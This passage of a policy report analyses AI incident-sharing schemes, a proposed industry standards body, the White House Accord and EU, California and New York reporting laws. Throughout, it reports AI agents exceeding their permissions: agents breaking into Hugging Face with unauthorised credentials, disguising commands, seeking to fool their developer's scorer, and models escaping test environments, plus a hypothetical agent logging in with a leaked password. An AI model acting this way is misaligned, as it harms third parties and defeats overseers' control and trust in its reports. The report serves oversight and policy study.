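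The most serious gap is the lack of legal protection. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish points out that a person who sues a member company can therefore demand the prompts and logs it has preserved. SAFE would require companies to keep detailed evidence of their own mistakes, and the only benefit it would offer them in return is the industry's good opinion.

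The Alliance can't close this gap by rewriting the draft. The FAA can waive a pilot's fine because the FAA is the one that would impose it. SAFE's members could promise not to sue each other, but a hospital outside the Alliance could still sue, and so could any regulator. Only lawmakers or regulators could offer companies protection like the FAA's.

The FAA's limits would be a good starting point if they did. A ten-day window would have to run from discovery, because Anthropic learned of the false police tip only after 72 days. The July breach might not qualify for protection, since it resembles an accident more than a near miss and OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face credentials without permission twice before. Excluding it seems right, because the public has little to gain from forgiving a serious break-in that the victim already knows about. Protection is more useful when it brings in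 reports of failed attempts that only the developer has seen.

The two organisations in the October case published full accounts without immunity or a legal duty to do so. Neely takes this as evidence that the market can build a safety record before the law does. Trajectory even disclosed that its supervision had a gap while a manager was on medical leave. But each organisation knew that the other was likely to publish. Hugging Face was in the same position when it went public before OpenAI did. A developer whose agent tried a stranger's password and failed may be the only one who knows, so it may not face the same pressure to publish.

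SAFE's open approach also weakens one reason to contribute. SAFE would publish its tests and detection rules, so OpenAI could use them without joining or reporting anything. In the earlier calculation, confidentiality alone did not make reporting worthwhile, but limiting the findings to contributors could. Free publication probably does the most good for safety, but it leaves SAFE relying on goodwill for reports. Weatherford acknowledged to Tech.eu that companies will always ask whether this sort of sharing is good for them.

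### When nobody can recall the model

The measures described so far assume that someone knows what the agent did. OpenAI could trace the July breach because its agents had saved Hugging Face credentials in files on OpenAI's own systems. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such record. GLM's developer could not see Hugging Face using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, and it could not have seen a harmful use either.

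Suppose the pharmacy chain downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on its own order records, and runs it as a purchasing agent on rented servers. The agent needs a price that it can't find. It discovers a wholesaler's password in an old file and logs in. This is unauthorised access under SAFE, but the knowledge and the power to act are spread over several parties:

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
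|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Almost nothing, unless someone sends it the log | Release a better version |
| Website that hosts the model file | How many people downloaded it | Post a warning or remove the file |
| Company that rents out the servers | The account and its network traffic | Suspend the account |
| Pharmacy chain, as deployer | Prompts, tool calls and permissions | Stop the agent, delete the password and tell the wholesaler |
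| Employee who set the task | The instructions and the result | Alert a manager |
| Wholesaler, as victim | A login at an odd hour | Change the password and ask questions |

The pharmacy chain should make the report, because it has the evidence and can stop the agent. A sensible general rule for open-weight models would be that whoever controls the running agent reports what it did. The draft invites deployers to take part, and the Alliance already includes some large businesses that could be in this position, such as Visa and Capital One. An ordinary pharmacy chain probably wouldn't join, and may not know that SAFE exists.

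The developer still needs to hear about the incident, because other people are running the same model. But the chain had modified the model, so the developer could reasonably ask whether those changes caused the problem. Running a shared test on both versions could settle this. If the original model tries the leaked password in 8 of 100 runs and the chain's version does so in 9, the behaviour was almost certainly there before the changes. If the original never tries it, the extra training is the more likely cause. SAFE proposes to publish reusable tests, which may help most in cases like this.

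Correcting the original would only partly solve the problem. If 50,000 organisations have downloaded the model and 60% switch to a better version within three months, 20,000 are still using the old one. Removing the file from the hosting website doesn't affect those copies. The website could email the people who downloaded the model, if it has their addresses, but it can't reach anyone who got a copy from someone else.

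Copies also change. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) concedes that released models are beyond any single developer's control and that modified versions can be hard to trace. A digital fingerprint calculated from a model file can identify exact copies, but it changes completely when anyone alters the file. It would therefore not identify the pharmacy chain's copy, which the chain altered on the first day.

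The best remedies are therefore often outside the model. The wholesaler can require a second proof of identity, and the chain can restrict its agent to an approved list of websites. Both measures work for the original model, the corrected one and every altered copy. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* divides an agent into seven layers, only one of which is the model. The others include the software that plans the agent's work, the rules on its permissions, and the means of stopping it. SAFE would review incidents across all seven layers, which suits open-weight models better than expecting the developer to fix everything.

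None of this helps when the deployer is a criminal. A gang that runs a modified model on its own computers won't file a report or stop using a version that the developer has replaced. In July, before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face considered whether an attacker of this kind was responsible. If one had been, Hugging Face's log of the attack might have been the only evidence.

Victims and members of the public therefore also need a way to report incidents. CSET has proposed a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The wholesaler could use the citizen route without knowing which model was involved or who had trained it. Government guidance on who is responsible for what is still at an early stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that people at NIST's workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and their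 partners, and that the agency plans new guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

### Open-source safety groups that already exist

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation hosts, is the organization most closely related to the Alliance. It builds security tools, writes good-practice guides and trains developers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35 Members* names it among the groups that helped set up the Alliance. The pharmacy chain could use OpenSSF's guidance to secure the software around its agent. A flaw in that software could also get a CVE number, but the agent's decision to use the wholesaler's password would not.

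ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in 2025, addresses a different problem by providing free software that helps online platforms find and review harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material. A website that hosts models could use tools like these to check uploads and handle complaints, but not to monitor what a downloaded model does on someone else's servers.

A third group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers part of the gap. CoSAI says one of its projects deals with the risks of using other people's models and with tracing where a model came from. With good records of a model's origin, the pharmacy chain would know which developer to contact. People from IBM and Anthropic chair CoSAI's technical committee, so Anthropic takes part in some open industry work on AI security even though it has stayed out of the Alliance.

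These three groups offer much of what an exchange would need to act on what it learns, including ways to distribute advice and people who maintain tools. But SAFE would be the first of these projects built mainly to collect confidential reports from companies about their own agents.

### What the sponsors gain from open models

Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, so it gains when more organisations download models. The Alliance argues on its website that open models extend competition beyond model developers to "chips, applications, and services". Many other members sell such services or related security products.

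The campaign for open models came first. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI on 24 July. Google and OpenAI added their names that weekend, but Anthropic did not. The Alliance launched the following Monday and called on regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Explaining Nvidia's motive, Weatherford told Tech.eu that new laws were under discussion in Washington and that the company was "trying to get in front of this conversation".

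The sponsors have an interest in this, but they also have a fair argument. In July, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis. But the Linux Foundation goes too far when it says that Hugging Face could respond only because it had access to open models. Closed developers could give trusted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, which would have solved the same problem. The Foundation also asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. Frontier Model Forum members want action against companies that copy their models through distillation, so each group's position on distillation suits its members' business.

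These interests could affect SAFE's recommendations. Several members presented their own tools alongside the draft, including Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can reach, and Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes these tools as covering the whole of AI security. If SAFE later recommends a configuration, a member whose product appears in it will gain customers. The tools are open source, so outsiders can inspect them, but SiliconANGLE quoted Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asking how anyone validates contributed code when volunteers do much of the work.

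A less obvious risk is that SAFE's statistics could make open models look safer than they are. Suppose closed and open models each cause 100 reportable events in a year. Developers of closed models see most of theirs and report 60. The open models run on thousands of private machines, and their deployers report 15. Open models would then look four times as safe in SAFE's records, and its sponsors would have an incentive to quote that figure to lawmakers. SAFE could reduce this risk by recording who detected each event and publishing separate totals for reports from developers, deployers and victims. Victims may not know what kind of model was involved, but they have much less reason to leave out incidents involving open models.

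## The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE and are planning a separate organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFE would collect reports from companies, while SAFA would write rules for testing models, reporting incidents and auditing developers. SAFA was first proposed in July 2026 as a watchdog under government supervision. By September the companies were reportedly going ahead without the government, and as of early December they had apparently not announced a launch.

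### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis was running Google DeepMind when he published the proposal on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the United States set up a standards body, mostly at the industry's expense. It would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from.
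2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US market.

The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months. It would eventually write private ones, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

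Under the essay's plan, the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

Developers had a practical reason to want a plan like this, because a fixed 30-day test would at least be predictable. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

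Two days after the essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei basically agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. They differed mainly on who should hold that power. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation.

The 30-day review before release would have missed the July breach, however, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules for developers' internal testing would have been more relevant.

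### From a public watchdog to a private one

The proposal quickly won support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a similar plan, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise the new body.

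That plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House reportedly told the three companies that the industry had to agree before the government would get involved.

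Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from two September articles in The Information, both with unnamed sources. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. Other outlets' repeats and summaries of these articles are not independent confirmation.

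The companies themselves have confirmed much less:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight | His own essay |
| OpenAI is working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body | OpenAI's statement of 15 September |
| The name SAFA and its functions | Unnamed sources |
| A launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Independence from the government | Unnamed sources |
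| Candidates for its leadership | Unnamed sources, whose accounts differ |

OpenAI's statement appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Hassabis had referred publicly to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body" but did not mention a joint plan with the other two companies.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, to be the body's chief executive. 李 reports that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list of candidates. None of the candidates appears to have publicly accepted a post.

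Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On 4 December he backed a set of principles that King Charles III presented to AI executives in London. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one of them: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, and they do not supply any of the missing details about SAFA.

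### Four jobs for the new body

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what earlier voluntary commitments mean in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

Common tests could help the most in comparing developers, because developers set different thresholds for similar dangers. If SAFA only specified how to run a test and publish the result, the three companies would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the hardest question.

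SAFA may be able to build on work already under way. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced work on a framework for risks unique to frontier AI. An ANSI-accredited committee is drafting it, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum supports the project. Adopting this framework would save SAFA time. If SAFA wrote a competing one, companies might choose whichever was easier to meet.

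The effect of the incident guidelines would depend heavily on how they define an incident. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's news, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. When California sued OpenAI in the autumn, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two figures cover different companies and events, but they suggest that reasonable thresholds could produce very different counts. Depending on the threshold, SAFA could receive a few dozen reports a year or more than its staff could read. It is also unclear whether SAFA would receive reports or only tell companies how to write them.

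Voluntary commitments need definitions, as two promises from September show. Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-level access", and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But an engineer who trains models can see far more than an employee in sales. Either company could let an evaluator read training data but not the agents' unedited reasoning, or read everything but publish nothing, and still claim to have kept its promise. SAFA could list the systems that an evaluator must be able to reach and the findings that a company may not suppress.

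Accreditation would let outsiders check that an auditor is competent and independent. Without it, a developer can choose an auditor that it expects to be lenient. Companies may choose their first auditors before SAFA exists, because they promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of December.

### Who tests, and who has to take part

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and they want SAFA to run its own tests as well.

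CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice because he had worked for Anthropic. A private body could offer better pay and steadier leadership.

But a government tester has advantages that would be hard for SAFA to copy. It can more easily use classified information to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the companies whose models it tests don't fund it. CAISI could keep the national security tests and SAFA could do the rest. The two could still interfere with each other's tests if both needed the same model during the same 30 days.

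Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need testing, so these developers could come under its standards later.

The choice of threshold has commercial effects. Suppose the founders' models score 85, 82 and 80 on SAFA's benchmark, and a smaller competitor's model scores 72. If the threshold is 70, the competitor has to pay for tests and perhaps delay its release. If the threshold is 75, it avoids both, but nobody checks a model that may be nearly as dangerous. The founders would have a commercial interest in the lower threshold, even if it was also the safer choice.

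### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell investments for their clients. Those firms fund FINRA, and the SEC supervises it, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) explains.

Most US brokerages that deal with the public have to join FINRA. It writes rules for its members, sends examiners to inspect their records, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules. The SEC approves most changes to those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties.

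Suppose a broker persuades a retired client to switch investments every month because the broker earns a commission on each switch. A FINRA examiner can find the trades in the firm's records and compare them with the rules, and FINRA can then fine the firm. If the firm refuses to pay, FINRA can expel it, and it loses the right to do most of its business.

SAFA would share little of this:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
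|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | SEC | Federal government | None at first |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later compulsory for frontier models | Undecided |
| Checks | Examines firms' records and conduct | Tests models before release | Supports outside testers, with its own role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Loss of access to the US market, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

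The lack of compulsion matters most. If an AI developer failed a SAFA test and released its model anyway, SAFA could publish the failure or expel the company, but the developer could still sell the model. Bad publicity might change the mind of a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but it would have much less effect on one whose customers mainly want the most capable model.

With so few members, SAFA would also depend more on each one's funding than FINRA does. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so if they all paid equally, losing one would cut its budget by about 0.03%. If SAFA's three founders paid equally, losing one would cut its budget by a third. Staff would know this when they wrote a critical report about a founder. A mandatory levy would help, but that would also require a law.

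SAFA's examiners would also have a harder job than FINRA's, who can check a suspicious trade against bank records and fairly settled rules. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model is safe to release, and a model may behave differently once it has new tools. SAFA would have to judge companies by methods it was still developing.

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, but it would be stricter in one respect. FINRA mostly examines how firms behave while they are in business, whereas his body would eventually decide whether a product could go on sale, which is closer to how the US approves medicines. The body would resemble FINRA much more in who pays for it and supervises it than in the work it does.

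Even with the SEC behind it, FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn quotes FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". For example, if proper compliance costs $20 million a year and a firm is fined $10 million every second year, it saves $15 million a year by breaking the rules.

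FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". According to SLCG, a consultancy, FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it may have been quick to find bad brokers, but the count of zero doesn't depend on its judgement. SAFA would start with weaker powers than FINRA, and its members would be much larger relative to it.

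### The dispute over self-regulation

Meta rejects industry-wide coordination and, according to ETV Bharat, believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang likewise calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve.

This argument is strongest when a developer's mistakes hurt the developer itself. A company whose chatbot insults customers will lose them. But in July the company harmed was Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Fladgate's summary also lists Meta, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies that confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments. Their existing incentives were evidently not strong enough to prevent this.

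Developers outside the leading group worry more about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

His later conduct fits that explanation, since Cohere was willing to accept common standards in a wider group. In November, it signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories agreed to permit some independent testing and to follow common technical standards. Google, one of SAFA's three planners, did not sign, and neither did Meta.

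Open-model developers have another reason to be suspicious of the plan. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. A standards body that these companies set up could easily treat openness itself as a risk.

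Hassabis proposed that open-source representatives sit on the board, that the same tests apply to open and closed models, and that less capable models from start-ups or universities be exempt. These protections are useful, but a few board seats won't help much if the founders choose all the other members. Testing the most capable open models before release also makes sense for safety, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

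Competition authorities see a similar danger. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had said that his staff discussed collaboration between AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

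The companies reply that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's request for clarity on "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange has the same problem, but SAFA's would be worse if it took on everything in Hassabis's essay. Publishing a common test for hacking ability shouldn't trouble a regulator much, but a joint slowdown by the three leading developers probably would.

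Government supervision would also help against antitrust claims. US courts have in some cases protected securities self-regulation from such claims because the SEC oversees it. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so its founders would be wise to leave any slowdown to governments.

Advocates of stronger regulation object that SAFA would be too weak. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, with independent audits of compliance. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient, and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told a trade publication that it was "not viable".

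In July, the reply to Bengio was that the voluntary stage would lead to a compulsory one. That argument is much weaker now, because only a government can make the tests compulsory and the US government is not taking part. Australia may be the first to make them compulsory. Piper Alderman describes a plan for a regulator that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. SAFA's tests could then provide evidence to a regulator with legal powers.

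李 reports a more cynical objection from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which is that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to show that they are responding to public concern. Three of the Forum's founders are behind SAFA, so they should be able to explain which tasks the Forum could not have taken on.

### The White House Accord

The White House meanwhile took a different approach. In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to strengthen their internal controls. The signatories were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The leaders of two of these companies had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator.

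Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the main commitments, and the Russian state outlet behind Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement at greater length:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
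| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments are more definite than anything public about SAFA, but the December deadline for technical controls applies only to a plan, and the companies can choose a later date for the controls themselves. Companies "will aim to" arrange the board committee, and the published commitments include no penalty.

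The standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of rules. One might require staff to stop a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet without permission, while another might require only a weekly review of the logs. That difference would have mattered at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff let a test continue after a security alert. Meta can support this arrangement without changing its position, since each company remains responsible for its own products.

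SAFA could supply the common standards that the Accord lacks, and the Accord could bring in companies that SAFA does not expect to cover at first. For example, the White House could ask all six auditors to apply SAFA's tests. Meta would have good reason to refuse those tests if its competitors had written them without it, so SAFA should settle its membership before it settles its standards.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

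OpenAI arranged its own outside checks in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with four evaluators, which OpenAI linked to its commitments under the Accord. Depending on the task, the evaluators can use model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also talk to the researchers responsible.

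| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct problems |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |

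This is a big improvement on testing a finished model for 30 days. Apollo will see records of the behaviour OpenAI flagged and how staff intervened, and it will examine some models that are not yet public. Evaluators with that access in May could have found the agents' message board two months before the breach. They would still have had to look in the right place, and none of the four agreements is described as a general search for incidents.

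The evaluators' independence is harder to judge. OpenAI chose them, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. OpenAI also set the scope of METR's investigation of the July breach and could redact the published report. The new agreements let evaluators work inside the company for longer, but that alone does not give them the right to publish unwelcome conclusions.

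SAFA's rules for auditors could establish that right and limit conflicts of interest. SAFA would have to apply those limits to itself too. Its reported list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject unusually well. But if they became advisers and kept their present roles, Barnes would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and Christiano would have ties to a government tester, a developer and the organisation setting standards for both.

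## Legal duties to report incidents to governments

SAFA could ask its members to report incidents, but it would have no legal power to compel them. The European Union and California already require incident reports from the largest developers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers settled the text of all three laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether such a breach must be reported depends on a few words in each law.

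### Three laws side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, as Hennis explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), an article for a training company. One falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and is not yet in force. Businesses that use these systems will have to report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty until December 2027 for the main group of high-risk systems.

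The other duty is already in force and matters more to frontier developers. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

California's reporting duty comes from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely, repeating its statement of purpose almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a March 2026 amendment brought the two laws closer together and cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%.

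| | EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| Reportable event | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" |
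| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public disclosure |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
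| In force | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls New York's 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's 15-day rule. When the period starts may matter as much as its length. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovering." New York's 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't wait for its managers to reach a formal conclusion. A lawyer could still ask whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

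The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one unreported incident would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected fine in California would be at most $100,000, which is small compared with the legal trouble a candid report can cause. California's duty to report also covers smaller frontier developers, but its penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

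In California, confidentiality mainly protects reports from public disclosure. The state can pass reports to its legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalty, is one of the officials who may pass them on. SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An OpenAI engineer who was worried about the agents' notes in May might have used this channel, but only if they believed in good faith that the danger could become catastrophic or that the company had broken the law. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's Act has no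 such protections.

### What counts as an incident

The EU's definition is based on the harm. An incident is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's four kinds of critical safety incident combine harm with the way it came about:

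- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, its trained parameters, that results in "death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

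The last kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists the same four kinds of incident for New York.

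The pharmacy case has different results under these definitions. If the chatbot's model is one with systemic risk, the child's hospitalisation is probably a serious incident in the EU, because the wrong dose led to serious harm to health. In California, the developer would have nothing to report, because the child's bodily injury resulted from a wrong answer rather than a loss of control of the model. Neither law requires a report if the father checks the packet in time.

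### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In the EU, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the breach led to none of the four results. Nobody died, and a company that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. As for "serious harm to property", Hugging Face's staff found no tampering with its public models. A regulator could reply that repairing systems and replacing credentials cost a substantial amount, or that the agents had read personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right.

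The Code is less favourable to OpenAI. It gives developers five days to make a first report when their model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 25 July. Its lawyers could argue that a voluntary code can't enlarge the Act's definition, and point out that the Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion describes the main model in the breach but probably not GPT-5.6 Sol. Hennis thinks the breach falls within the Act, which seems the better reading, mostly because of the Code.

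In California, the first three kinds of incident fail quickly because nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth depends on how a court would read four phrases:

| Words in SB 53 | Why OpenAI might have had to report | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques" | Agents disguised some commands as others | Breaking into a server is not deception, and the disguises METR saw were small |
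| "against the frontier developer" | Agents looked for ways to fool OpenAI's own scorer | The attack itself was against Hugging Face |
| "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | ExploitGym tests hacking, not the deception of OpenAI | OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | About 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered | Entering one company's systems is a long way from a billion dollars of damage |

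The case would probably depend on the last phrase. Because it refers to risk, the state would not need to prove heavy damage, but it would have to show how an attack on a model-hosting company made a catastrophe more likely, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about that. If the breach qualified on 20 July, OpenAI's report was due in California on 4 August, and New York's deadline would have been 23 July. If OpenAI first learned of the deception from METR's analysis, published on 26 August, the Californian deadline could have been as late as 10 September.

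None of these reports would have gone to Hugging Face. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July. But the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, and the company didn't yet know whether a frontier model was involved. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

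### A federal demand without a federal law

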